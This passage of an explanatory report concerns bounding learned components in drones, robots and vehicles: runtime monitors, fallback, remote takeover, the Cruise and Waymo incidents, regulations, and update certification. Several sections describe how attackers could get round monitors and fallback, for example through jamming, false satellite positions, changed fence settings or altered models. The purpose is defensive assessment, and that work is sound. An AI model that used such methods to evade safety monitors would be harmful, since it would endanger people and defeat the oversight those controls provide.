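The standards organisation ASTM International describes this arrangement in F3269. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), replaced one from 2017. ASTM lists it as active and included it in the volume of aviation standards issued in May (ASTM, 2026). Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including people from the FAA and Boeing, explained the reasons for the revision. The involvement of people from the FAA does not oblige an authority to accept a drone built to the standard.

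F3269 was written with drones in mind. It calls the untrusted part a "complex function", which may be a neural network, an off-the-shelf component or even a human pilot. The designer has to develop the monitor, the switch and the trusted controller to the level of assurance a safety assessment requires, but the complex function does not have to meet it. The standard is also meant to let designers upgrade the complex function after approval with few changes to the certification.

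The designer must work out the system's coverage, meaning the conditions in which at least one monitor can detect the problem and at least one trusted controller can deal with it. If the parcel drone's monitor works in winds up to 15 metres per second but its braking is proven only up to 10, the coverage ends at 10. The drone may rely on the monitor and controller only within that coverage. The designer must also add up every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and an assessor can use the total as t in the stopping formula.

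In the standard, a trusted program called the "input manager" checks all data before the monitor uses it. It rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and compares independent measurements. The input manager is the right place to catch a false position, although it may miss a slow drift if the drone has only motion sensors to compare the position with. ASTM has a separate specification for drone positioning, F3609-25, and a maker whose drone relies on a no-fly line would do well to use it alongside this standard.

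F3269 also recommends an acceptable rate of false alarms, which can make a device less safe by leading people to disable its protections. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot expected a single unnecessary pull-up to make most pilots switch off a fighter jet's collision-avoidance system. The system's developers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. They measured when pilots would pull up on their own and designed the system to act later than that, with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. A delivery company whose drones stop for no reason several times a day will similarly be tempted to loosen the limits.

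### Flight tests with a pilot trying to break the limit

A monitor that switches abruptly can make an aircraft jerk back and forth at the boundary. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a system that mixes the two controllers' commands instead. It repeatedly simulates what would happen if the trusted controller took over now, and calculates h, the smallest margin to any limit along that path. The trusted controller's share of the command is

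λ = e^(−βh)

for positive h, where β is a number the designer chooses, and the pilot's share is 1 − λ. With β = 1, the trusted controller has a 5% share at a margin of 3, a 61% share at a margin of 0.5 and full control when the margin reaches zero.

The team installed the system on a modified F-16 and ran 14 test scenarios in September 2024. The trusted manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. In one test, the pilot commanded rolls towards a no-fly line for about 25 seconds, and the jet flew alongside the line without crossing it. The jet also stayed within its height limits throughout. In an earlier test of the method, a small quadrotor flying at over 100 km/h stopped before a virtual wall.

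The jet exceeded its g-force limit by fractions of a g because its real response was more complicated than the software's simplified model. When the pilot pushed against the height floor, the jet bounced gently up and down. The system also began intervening higher above the floor than necessary.

These are good tests of the central claim because the pilot deliberately gave unsafe commands, as a hijacker or an altered model might. But the tests did not include false position data, so they did not cover the weakness in the no-fly example. The first author runs a company that develops this technology for robots.

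### Faults in how drones change modes

A correct monitor is useless if the drone does not act on its request to brake or land. Drones have many flight modes, such as take-off, autonomous flight, position hold and landing, and several programs can request a change of mode. The autopilot and the mission application follow different rules, and a human pilot can intervene at any moment.

Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, searched for faults in these mode changes on a search-and-rescue drone system that their group had developed. They used fuzzing, which means running many automatically varied tests. In each simulated flight, they requested a mode change in a particular phase after a random delay, and in some flights they added wind, satellite-signal noise or a virtual fence. They ran 11,160 tests in 248 hours,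 and 77 failed.

Software grouped these failures into 11 kinds, which the team reviewed with the system's lead architect. Seven were real faults in how the system changed modes, one was a fault in the PX4 autopilot, and three were errors in the rules used to judge the tests. The real faults included the drone ignoring a command to land while hovering, and ignoring a human pilot who tried to take control during take-off.

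The take-off fault depended on when the pilot asked to take over. The drone ignored every request made within one second, 65% of those made between one and five seconds, and none made later. A tester who waited ten seconds would have concluded that the function worked.

The team then tried six of the real faults on a physical drone, and four appeared again. In one flight, the drone switched back and forth between autonomous flight and landing until the pilot stepped in to prevent a crash. The two faults that did not reappear both involved the virtual fence, which was inconsistent outdoors and often triggered earlier than expected. Simulation is therefore weak evidence of how well the fence will keep a drone out of closed airspace.

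The developers had found only one of the seven faults in 18 months of simulation and field testing. The study covers a single system, so other drones may have fewer faults or more. The 77 failures in 11,160 tests are also a poor guide to how often a drone would fail in service, because the researchers chose the test conditions. The study is useful to an assessor because it shows that ordinary testing missed faults that appear only within a window of a few seconds. An assessor could reasonably ask a maker for tests that trigger each safety function in every phase of flight and at many different delays.

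The tests also show how an intruder might get around a limit. The team used ordinary ground-control software to set what the drone should do at the virtual fence, and one option was only to issue a warning. An intruder with access to such software could choose that option and fly across the fence. A monitor limits a hijacker only if changing its settings requires a separate permission the hijacker lacks.

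### Proving things about the network itself

Engineers can also try to prove mathematically that a neural network will always follow a rule. This method, called formal verification, covers every input in a defined range, not just the inputs that someone tested.

For example, a tiny network might have one input x between 0 and 2, and two neurons that compute max(0, x) and max(0, x − 1). Its output is the first neuron's value minus the second's, and the rule to prove is that the output is never negative.

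A quick estimate treats the neurons separately. The first lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the output might be as low as −1, and the estimate can't prove the rule. The tool then splits the problem where the second neuron switches on. If x is at most 1, the second neuron gives 0 and the output is x, which is not negative. If x is above 1, the output is x − (x − 1), which is 1. The rule therefore holds for all infinitely many inputs.

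The number of cases can double with every neuron, so a network with 300 neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, more than the number of atoms in the universe. Verification tools rule out most cases by showing that many neurons cannot switch within the range being checked, but this gets harder as networks and ranges grow.

A historical example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Developers trained 45 small networks to replace a very large table of advice. Each has 300 neurons, about 13,000 weights and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University proved that some of these networks follow certain rules. For example, within a certain range of distances and speeds, the networks they checked never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They also found an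 input that made one network break a required rule.

Networks that process images are much larger. Butler and colleagues write that research on formal methods for models with several million parameters will take another five to eight years. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) report in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that engineers still face severe problems when they apply verification directly to large general-purpose models, which some newer drones use for planning.

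Size is probably the lesser problem, because tools and computers improve. It is harder to state what to prove. "Another aircraft is straight ahead" can be defined as a range of distances and angles, but "a person is in the picture" has no such definition. For image networks, engineers therefore usually prove something narrower, such as that changing each pixel by at most one brightness level will not alter the answer for one particular photograph. That proof does not cover other photographs, or larger changes such as those caused by a printed umbrella.

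A proof also doesn't show that the inputs are accurate. If a false signal made another aircraft appear farther away than it is, the ACAS Xu networks would still follow every proven rule but give the wrong advice.

Zheng and colleagues recommend concentrating proofs on the parts whose correct behaviour engineers can specify. The monitor and the trusted controller are good candidates. The stopping formula is one line of arithmetic, so engineers can readily prove that the program applies it correctly for every speed and distance.

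### Whether limits are enough

The case for relying on limits is strong. If the monitor works, it does not matter how or why the AI fails, so the maker does not have to find every hidden trigger or explain every decision. The limits also cover attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as they work through the AI's commands. An assessor can check the monitor like any other simple program.

| Case | What a monitor can limit | What remains |
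|---|---|---|
| Hijacked control | The intruder's commands, if they all pass through the monitor | An intruder who can change the monitor's settings |
| False position | Height, if an air-pressure sensor measures it | Any boundary calculated from the false position |
| Misleading sign | How close the device comes to an object that a simple sensor can detect | The choice of an occupied roof; a missed stop sign |
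| Altered model | Every command, whatever the trigger | Harm that the device can do inside its limits |

The main objection is that a monitor often has to rely on the neural network it is checking. A monitor can stop a drone at a line because the line is a set of coordinates. To stop a robot from hitting a person, it needs the person's position, and usually only the network can supply that. If the network misses the person, the monitor treats the path as empty and lets the robot drive on. Zheng and colleagues point out that safety rules concern objects and the distances between them, while a network receives pixels, and its errors carry over into the scene description that the rest of the system uses. They suggest that the network should report its uncertainty and output "unknown" when it cannot tell. This helps in fog, but not when the network is confidently wrong.

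Defenders of limits can reply that the monitor only has to detect that something is there, not recognise it as a person, and a distance sensor can do that. How well this works depends largely on speed. A pavement robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, stops within 1.5 metres, so it is practical for it to stop for anything that close, whether a child or a rubbish bin. A forward distance sensor could also have kept a metre between the two commercial drones that crashed into patterned umbrellas and the umbrellas they hit.

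A delivery van travelling at 15 metres per second needs 22.5 metres to stop, even in an emergency stop at 7.5 metres per second squared. On a town street there is almost always something within that distance, such as a parked car or a hedge on a bend. A van that braked for all of these would hardly move, so it has to use the network to tell a hedge from a pedestrian.

The parcel drone is somewhere in between. A sensor under the drone will detect a car on the landing pad, but a child lying in long grass may raise the reading by no more than the grass does. The operator could remove most of the risk by restricting landings to registered, fenced spots, but few customers have such a spot.

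Limits are therefore enough for hazards that a simple sensor can measure, including most of the ways a slow robot can hurt people. For a fast vehicle or a landing drone, the maker still needs evidence that the detector itself works, including against an attacker, which is difficult to test. Lower speed reduces the evidence needed, because it shortens the stopping distance and lets a simple sensor catch more hazards in time. Both Hobbs and colleagues and ASTM warn against using run-time assurance as an excuse for a poor main controller, and that warning matters most for perception.

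## Fallback when the AI or the radio link fails

Fallback is what a device does when it cannot continue as planned, for example because its AI, a sensor or the radio link has failed. It should end in a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as stopped or landed. If a run-time monitor stops the parcel drone in front of a no-fly line, the drone hovers, but it still has to land somewhere before its battery runs out.

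The exact definition of that state matters to an assessor. According to BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, the British standards body defined it in January 2020 as a state in which a collision is as unlikely as possible, then changed this in June to a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. The newer wording is easier to check because anyone can see whether a van has stopped. But a van that breaks down on a railway crossing is also stable and stopped, and only the older wording clearly rules it out.

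### From the fault to a safe state

The device first has to detect the fault. A lost radio link is easy to detect, because the control station can send a short message every second and the drone can count the missing ones. The designer decides how many to allow. If the drone reacts after two seconds, any building that blocks the signal for that long will interrupt the delivery. If it waits 30 seconds, it flies 450 metres at 15 metres per second with nobody able to stop it.

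A failure of the AI is harder to detect, because a detector can wrongly report an empty landing pad with high confidence and trigger no fault. Engineers can watch how the device behaves, for example how close it gets to other vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations, summarises an October 2026 paper in which the European Commission tested such measures on recordings of human driving that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that, given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, the distance would identify the crash about 88% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5.

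These measures are useful for monitoring a fleet but too weak to trigger a fallback by themselves, because normal driving is much more common than crashes. A trigger that fired wrongly in 1% of normal ten-second stretches would stop each car about once every 17 minutes of normal driving.

Once it has detected a fault, the device chooses a response, usually from a list that its designers fixed in advance: hover, return, land, stop or hand over to a person. The right choice depends on what still works and on conditions such as wind and remaining charge. A drone that loses its link four kilometres from the depot and flies back at an airspeed of 15 metres per second gets home in under four and a half minutes in calm air. A headwind of 10 metres per second cuts its ground speed to 5 metres per second, and the trip takes more than 13 minutes. A drone that always returns home may therefore run out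 of battery over a housing estate. A better design keeps calculating whether the remaining charge is enough and switches to the nearest surveyed landing site when it isn't.

The device must carry out its fallback response without the part that failed. A drone that lands because its detector has failed cannot use it to find a clear spot, so it needs a surveyed site or a separate sensor. The switching rule can transfer control of the motors to a trusted controller, but the device still needs a safe place to go.

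Finally, the drone confirms that its rotors have stopped and that it is no longer moving, then reports its position. Someone may still have to fetch it, for example if it is stuck in a tree and could fall. If the link is still down, the operator has to locate the drone from its last known position and the flight plan.

### What is safe for a drone, a robot and a car

The same response can be harmless for one device and dangerous for another.

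| Response | Parcel drone | Pavement robot | Car or van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | A pause only, because hovering uses up the battery | Safe on the pavement, dangerous on a crossing | May be hit from behind or block an ambulance |
| Return to base | Works with enough battery and a reliable position | Possible, but stopping is usually simpler | Rarely practical with a fault |
| Go somewhere safer | Land at a surveyed site | Finish crossing and stop at the kerb | Pull over, which requires working sensors |
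| Hand over to a person | A person picks a command, such as "land" | A person can steer at walking pace | A person in the car may drive; a remote one mostly advises |

The pavement robot has the easiest fallback, which is to stop, except on a crossing. If its link drops in the middle of an eight-metre road, stopping would leave it in the traffic, while reaching the kerb takes less than three seconds at 1.5 metres per second. The designer can prevent this by letting the robot start to cross only when it could finish without the link. A camera failure halfway across is worse, because the robot must either stop in the road or drive blind. A separate distance sensor would at least let it creep forward.

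A car has the hardest choice of fallback. Stopping in its lane needs almost no perception but leaves an obstacle in traffic. Pulling over clears the lane, but the car has to detect what is beside and underneath it, and it may be stopping because its perception has failed.

### What the rules for drones require

The EU regulation on drone products requires several classes of shop-bought drone to have a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost link or, if that fails, to end the flight with as little effect as possible on people in the air and on the ground. Drones built for the EU's standard scenarios in the "specific" category also need a way to end the flight that is independent of the automatic flight control system. It must force the drone down and stop it from flying sideways under power.

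Such a termination function is deliberately crude. It is meant to keep an unresponsive drone from reaching an airport or a crowd, even if the drone is destroyed. The independence requirement helps protect against attacks, because an intruder who controls the flight software cannot use that software to disable the termination function. The function is also a security risk, because anyone who can trigger it can bring the drone down wherever it is.

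The American Part 108 proposal, which is not yet final, would replace the traditional pilot with two roles, neither of which would require a pilot's certificate. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety and security of all the company's flights, and a flight coordinator would watch individual flights and intervene when necessary. The drone would fly itself, and staff would use simplified controls to choose an action such as landing instead of steering by hand.

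The proposal would allow a company with a package-delivery permit to have up to 100 active drones. This is a limit on fleet size, not on how many drones one coordinator may watch. Because the staff cannot fly the drone out of trouble, the quality of its pre-programmed responses matters more than it does for a drone with a pilot.

### What the rules for automated vehicles require

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs approval of the driving systems in fully automated cars, vans, buses and lorries. The original version, since amended by the Commission, covers vehicles that work in a defined area, vehicles that run between fixed points, and automated parking. When a vehicle cannot continue, it performs a "minimal risk manoeuvre" and stops in a safe condition. The manufacturer must describe its fallback strategy and the situations in which the vehicle asks a remote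 operator for help.

A wider set of rules is close to taking effect. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, in two votes on identical requirements, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). One vote was under a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's approvals. The other was under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China and has no mutual recognition of approvals. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start bringing the rules into its own law, and must explain in writing if it decides it cannot.

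The 1958 version, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the member countries object within six months. Blocking it would take objections from 13 of the 62 members by the end of January 2027. This is unlikely, because more than half of the members voted in June and all of those votes were in favour.

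The regulation covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and the two classes of light four-wheelers, L6 and L7, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Some of France's road-going delivery robots could therefore fall under it, but pavement robots do not. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that UN expert groups concluded that delivery robots may need their own category.

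The regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case and reports from the road than on tests with a pass mark. The safety case must cover fallback. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a June 2026 amendment on how the manufacturer describes the system's response to failures, including fallback operation, redundancy and diverse systems that are unlikely to fail together.

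Some of the automated driving systems that the UN regulation covers rely on a "fallback user", a person in the vehicle who takes over driving on request. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by a security vendor, explains that the system must check that this person is ready before handing over. If the person does not respond, the vehicle must reach what the UN text calls a "mitigated risk condition" on its own. Systems without a fallback user must always do this themselves.

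The UN rules specify when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how it gets there or where it stops. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed guidance that the vehicle should be fully stopped with the parking brake on. Its examples of stopping places range from the nearest parking space to the middle of the lane. This freedom makes sense because the best place to stop depends on the road and on what has failed. In April 2026, the engineering society SAE proposed clarifying that vehicles with and without a fallback user must both aim for a safe location, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026).

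SAE also pointed out, according to a GlobalAutoRegs entry on its proposal, that manufacturers would not have to report a vehicle that stopped in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way there. A failure to stop would count against the manufacturer, but the authority might never learn that a vehicle had stopped across a fire station's exit. This is a serious omission because these reports are the main way to learn whether fallback works.

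### How quickly a person can take over

Handing control to a person works only if the person has time to understand the situation. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton published an experiment in which a simulated self-driving car prompted 26 people to take the wheel when there was no emergency. The median time to take over was about 4.6 seconds when they had nothing else to do and about 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. The slowest took almost 26 seconds. At 15 metres per second, a car covers 69 metres in 4.6 seconds and 390 metres in 26.

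The simulator participants were already sitting in the car with the road in front of them. A remote operator may have been helping another vehicle, and has to open the video, work out where the stopped vehicle is and find out why it stopped. Taking over therefore probably takes a remote operator longer, though the simulator results cannot be used to estimate how much longer. The operator may also need more time to understand the situation after taking the controls, since a person can start steering before noticing a cyclist on the left.

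The link also adds delay. If the video arrives 0.2 seconds late and the command takes another 0.1 seconds to reach the vehicle, a van at 15 metres per second moves 4.5 metres in that time, while a pavement robot at 1.5 metres per second moves 45 centimetres. Remote steering is therefore workable for a slow robot and hazardous for a van in traffic. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems*, a review by Ali, Manzoor and colleagues of research from 2012 to 2026, similarly recommends cloud control for slow tasks such as fleet planning, and finds that fast safety functions usually have to stay on the device or close to it.

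The EU regulation handles the delay by limiting what the remote operator may do. Under the 2022 text, the operator may ask the vehicle to stop, confirm a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes while standing still, or change its route. After an emergency stop, the operator may also ask it to move to a nearby spot at no more than 6 kilometres per hour. The operator may never drive the vehicle, because the system must keep driving itself. Vehicles that a person can also drive from inside may switch between manual and automated driving only at a standstill.

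### How many devices one person can watch

The number of devices per person depends on how often they need help, how long each request takes and how long a device can safely wait. Suppose each pavement robot needs help once an hour, for a minute and a half on average. An operator with 20 robots is then busy for 30 minutes in every hour, or half the time. If requests arrive independently and vary randomly in length, the average wait is

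W = S × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where S is the average length of a request and ρ is the share of time the operator is busy. With 20 robots, the average wait is 1.5 minutes. With 32 robots the operator is busy 80% of the time and the wait rises to 6 minutes. With 38 it is more than 28 minutes, although the operator still has three minutes free in every hour.

A robot parked on a pavement can wait six minutes for an operator without hurting anyone, but a hovering drone cannot wait nearly as long, and a car in a traffic lane should not. The ratio of twenty robots per operator that Woowa Brothers reports in Seoul therefore does not carry over to drones. One operator can responsibly supervise fifty drones only if every drone can land safely without the operator's response.

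EASA told a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026 that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". According to EASA, a workable human role includes training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery. For the parcel drone, this means that the operator has practised handling the failure, knows that the decision is theirs, gets an alert early enough, has an override command that works, and can bring the flight to a safe end. If any of these is missing, the operator can do little to prevent an accident but can still be blamed for it. EASA also warns that people may trust a system too much or too little. An operator who has approved 500 uneventful landings will probably approve the next one without studying the image.

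EASA suggests that authorities ask whether the expected role is realistic in abnormal operations as well as normal ones. This is the right test because staffing plans are usually based on normal days. DGITM (2024), a directorate of France's transport ministry, distinguishes a remote operator, who carries out the interventions, from a remote supervisor, who checks that the procedures are followed. The supervisor could catch an operator who approves everything, as long as the company doesn't give both jobs to the same person.

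### Cruise: the wrong response to a collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at roughly 7 miles per hour.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, with a technical reconstruction by the engineering firm Exponent. According to their report, published in January 2024, the car's software detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact. The software was programmed to respond to side impacts by pulling over and clearing the lane. The pedestrian's lower legs were visible to one of the car's side cameras the whole time, but the software did not classify or track them.

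The car did many things that fallback rules ask for. It detected the event, chose a response from its list and headed for a safer place. But it confidently chose that response based on a faulty diagnosis, then moved without first confirming that nobody was underneath. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

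Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software so that the car would stay in place after such a collision. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, noted in its comments to NHTSA that the draft UN rules similarly required a vehicle to remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directed it to move. The Alliance objected that the rule seems to assume such an agent will soon be close by, which is often untrue in the United States.

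The objection is fair, because a damaged car stopped on a fast road can cause a second crash. But moving the car is much more dangerous when someone may be under it than when it has only lost a wing mirror, and the Cruise car could not distinguish these cases. A reasonable rule would let the vehicle move once a person has checked images of the space beneath and around it. Manufacturers would have to plan from the start for cameras that cover those areas.

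Cruise's reporting also failed. NHTSA later imposed a $1.5 million penalty because the company's first reports of the crash left out the dragging. An authority that had only those reports would have learned that a car hit a pedestrian whom another driver's car had knocked into its path, but nothing about the fallback.

### Waymo: too many requests at once

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Some driverless cars from Waymo, Google's sister company, stopped at junctions and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service.

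Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests, and some cars waited too long for an answer. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

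Asking for confirmation was a sensible precaution for any single car, but it caused trouble when the whole fleet asked at the same time. Suppose ten workers each need 30 seconds per request. If 100 requests are spread over an hour, the workers are busy about 8% of the time and almost every car gets an immediate answer. If all 100 arrive together, the last car waits five minutes in the junction. A company that planned its staffing from the hourly average would not have foreseen this delay.

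The waiting-time formula fails here because it assumes that requests are independent, but power cuts, storms, road closures and software updates affect many vehicles at once. The same assumption makes failure-free test hours look like stronger evidence than they are. An assessor should ask how the fleet behaves when every vehicle needs help and nobody answers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, British officials suggested in October 2026 that UN negotiators might develop requirements for that situation. The US guidance that NHTSA is updating may also include a chapter on remote assistance, but the guidance is voluntary and the agency is taking comments until July 2027.

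### Fallback as a target

An attacker who knows how a device responds to a failure can trigger that response by causing the failure, most easily by jamming. A thief who knows that a drone lands when it loses its link can park a van with a jammer under the route and collect the parcel. The European requirement for predictable behaviour helps air traffic and people on the ground, but it also makes this kind of theft easier to plan.

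The designer can make jamming less profitable by having the drone climb or turn back along its route before it resorts to landing. A jammer has a limited range, so the drone will often recover its link within a minute. This works only if the drone can still determine its position. If a better-equipped attacker also jams the satellite signal, the drone can hold its height with an air-pressure sensor but drifts with the wind. In a wind of 5 metres per second, it moves 300 metres in a minute. Cameras that compare the ground with stored images can reduce the drift, but they again rely on learned software.

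Return to base is a poor fallback when the drone is receiving false satellite signals. If the drone's calculated position is 60 metres east of the true one, it will land 60 metres west of the surveyed pad, perhaps on a road. The operator's map would show a normal landing.

The takeover channel gives an attacker a more direct way in, and the operator's powers limit what an intruder can do. Under the 2022 EU text, someone with a stolen operator login could stop a vehicle, change its route or move it at walking pace, but not drive it into a crowd. This protection works only if the vehicle itself rejects every other command. If only the operator's software enforces the limits, an intruder can bypass it and send commands directly to the vehicle.

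The EU regulation requires the manufacturer to describe how it protects against "simple unauthorised" activation and interventions. A password would probably meet that wording. European Commission rules on the driving system leave protection against more capable attackers largely to the separate cybersecurity approval.

Stopping a vehicle can also be an attack. The British paper on remote support describes "remote termination", which disables the automated driving system until someone lifts the order. This is useful after a bad software update, but an attacker could use it to leave hundreds of cars standing in the road at once, as happened unintentionally in the Waymo case. The company can lower this risk by requiring a second person to approve any order that affects more than a few vehicles, and by having vehicles finish their manoeuvre and pull over before they shut down.

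Even without a login, an attacker may be able to flood the remote staff with requests by making many vehicles uncertain at the same time. Jamming the mobile network around a stadium could do this. A vehicle elsewhere that needs urgent help then has to wait.

### Which schemes test fallback under attack

Most schemes examine fallback and attacks separately. The EU regulation's failure scenarios concern components that break, and its critical scenarios include bad weather and connection problems. Its definition of operational safety covers foreseeable misuse and errors by other road users, which might include a deceptive sign, but none of these definitions mentions an attacker. Regulation 155 covers attackers, but the authority tests only a sample, guided by the manufacturer's risk ratings. Both regulations could easily leave out a test in which someone jams the van's link in the middle of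 a junction.

British drone guidance comes closest to requiring such a test, because at SAIL III the operator has to evaluate its own protections, including jamming detection. The Australian guidance calls for similar proof where losing a function would be hazardous. Part 108 would probably not cover jamming. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, only the maker checks whether a delivery robot's essential functions still work after an incident.

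The table shows how the four attack cases interact with fallback, and what an assessor could test.

| Case | Does the attack trigger a fallback? | Useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked control | Usually not, because the link works and the commands look valid | Send commands outside the operator's permitted list directly to the device |
| False position | Only if another sensor disagrees | Force a return and a landing with a false satellite position |
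| Misleading sign | Usually not, because a confident mistake raises no alarm | Check whether an operator given the camera image rejects the landing |
| Altered model | Only if an independent monitor notices the result | Trigger the fallback with the learned component disconnected |

All four attacks can happen without causing a fault that would trigger the fallback. Fallback mainly protects against jamming and broken parts, and a manufacturer should not count it as protection against deception unless something independent can trigger it.

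Testing fallback under jamming is not especially difficult. The assessor needs a closed site with permission to block the signals, or a shielded hall for a small robot, and a list of moments to jam them: take-off, descent, the middle of a crossing, and the handover itself. The timing matters, since Chambers and colleagues found a drone that ignored a pilot's request to take over during the first second of take-off. Ali and colleagues list certifying fallback as an open problem for cloud-assisted machines. Agreeing on which combinations of failures a device must survive is probably harder than running the test.

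### Whether a person should always be able to take control

Many people expect machines to have manual controls for emergencies, and the EU's AI Act requires human override for high-risk systems. The best argument for human override is that designers cannot foresee everything. Nobody at Cruise had planned for a pedestrian being trapped under a car after an impact that the software misclassified as a side collision, but a human driver would have got out to look.

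Manual control has drawbacks as a fallback. People who rarely drive lose practice, and someone who takes over in a crisis has little time to understand it. Intruders could also use the channel for manual control. Some vehicles have no seat or steering wheel, so adding onboard controls would make little sense. According to GlobalAutoRegs, 2025 proposals to amend the UN's braking rules relax the requirements for manual control in two new classes of automated vehicle, while the steering proposals keep baseline requirements for those classes and provide for remote control.

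There is also disagreement about vehicles with a driver's seat. In autumn 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed that a system without a fallback user should begin handing over only if it judges that the person is available to drive. It would reduce its control gradually and could take full control back if the person was not driving safely. This would protect a passenger who wakes up and grabs the wheel. But it would also let the software decide whether a person is fit to overrule it, and the system may judge that someone is driving unsafely when they are responding to a sign it misread.

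Much of the dispute comes from treating stopping a device and steering it as the same kind of control. The case for always being able to stop a device is much stronger than the case for always being able to steer it. Stopping takes little skill or awareness, and a pavement robot can have a physical stop button, which a remote attacker cannot press. Bystanders would sometimes press it for fun, and the company would have to accept some late deliveries.

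Remote steering is worth allowing where the device is slow enough for a remote person to keep up, such as a robot stuck behind a rubbish bin. For a van in traffic, the remote person should be able to order a stop and then help the vehicle move away at walking pace. A drone's emergency command has to be "land at the nearest safe site", because stopping the rotors would drop it on anyone below. The operator can rely on this command only if the drone carries a list of safe sites and can reach one without the radio link, satellites or network that may have caused the problem.

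## Keeping a certificate valid after software and models change

A drone that can reach a safe landing site without a network connection during testing may lose that ability with the next software update. An assessor examines one version of a device against the attacks known at the time, so the certificate is good evidence about that version but weaker evidence about later ones.

A certificate can also go out of date when the maker changes nothing. A delivery robot may encounter a new kind of electric scooter that was not in its detector's training data, or someone may publish an attack that nobody considered during the assessment. The maker's updates are easier to control, because somebody has to decide on each one. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI, which developers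 train before release, from "learning" AI, which adapts in use. A robot with learned AI changes only when its maker installs a new model, so the maker and certifier can check at each installation whether the approval still holds.

### An update from change to rollback

Suppose the delivery van's network misses stop signs half covered in snow, and the manufacturer retrains it on thousands of snowy photographs. In countries that apply it, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) governs the resulting software update. Like Regulation 155, it requires a certificate for the manufacturer's processes, here its software update management system, and an approval for each vehicle model. According to the software vendor itemis, it covers updates made by cable in a workshop as well as those sent wirelessly.

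The manufacturer first records the purpose of the update, the systems it may affect and which of those have type approval. An identification number, the RXSWIN, labels the approved software of each system. The testing company UL explains that the number for steering, which falls under UN Regulation 79, starts with "RX79". The manufacturer must be able to show which software versions each number covers. For a van with a neural network, the list of versions should include the weights file, because two vans with the same code but different weights can drive differently.

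In the impact assessment that follows, the manufacturer has to check whether the update changes anything in the approval documents or affects an approved function, and whether the old test results still cover the vehicle. Engineers cannot trace the effects of retraining as they can with changed lines of code, so they can only compare how the old and new models behave.

Comparing the two networks by their total errors can hide new ones. Suppose the old network misses 20 signs in 10,000 test photographs and the new one misses 12. The new network may have fixed 17 of the old errors and added 9 of its own. If all nine are signs at dusk, the van may be safer on average but more dangerous at dusk. The manufacturer therefore needs a list of the new errors. It also needs to repeat any tests with doctored signs, since training on snow could make the network easier or harder to fool with stickers.

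If the update affects an approval, the manufacturer applies to the authority for an extension or a new approval. If not, it keeps the record and goes ahead with the update. The manufacturer judges this first, so the authority may see a doubtful case only when it audits the records.

The manufacturer then signs the update, and the van checks the signature before installing it. If installing the update while driving could be unsafe, the manufacturer must make sure nobody can drive the van until installation finishes. Signing a model does not protect against training data poisoned beforehand.

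A cautious manufacturer sends the new version to a few vehicles first. Thirty vans driving ten hours a day complete 3,000 hours of driving in ten days, which gives a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs on average once in 1,000 hours. A trial in June will not reveal faults that appear only in snow or only when someone attacks the vehicle.

Rollback returns the van to its previous version. UL describes a duty to be able to roll back when an update fails or is interrupted. That duty doesn't cover a neural network that installs correctly but then misses signs at dusk, so the manufacturer should plan for that case separately. Rolling back also restores the previous version's trouble with snow, so the van may have to stay parked in winter weather until a better version is ready. An attacker might also try to force a rollback, because the older version has a genuine signature and known flaws.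 The van should accept an older version only with fresh permission from the manufacturer.

### Two drones that cut their motors in the air

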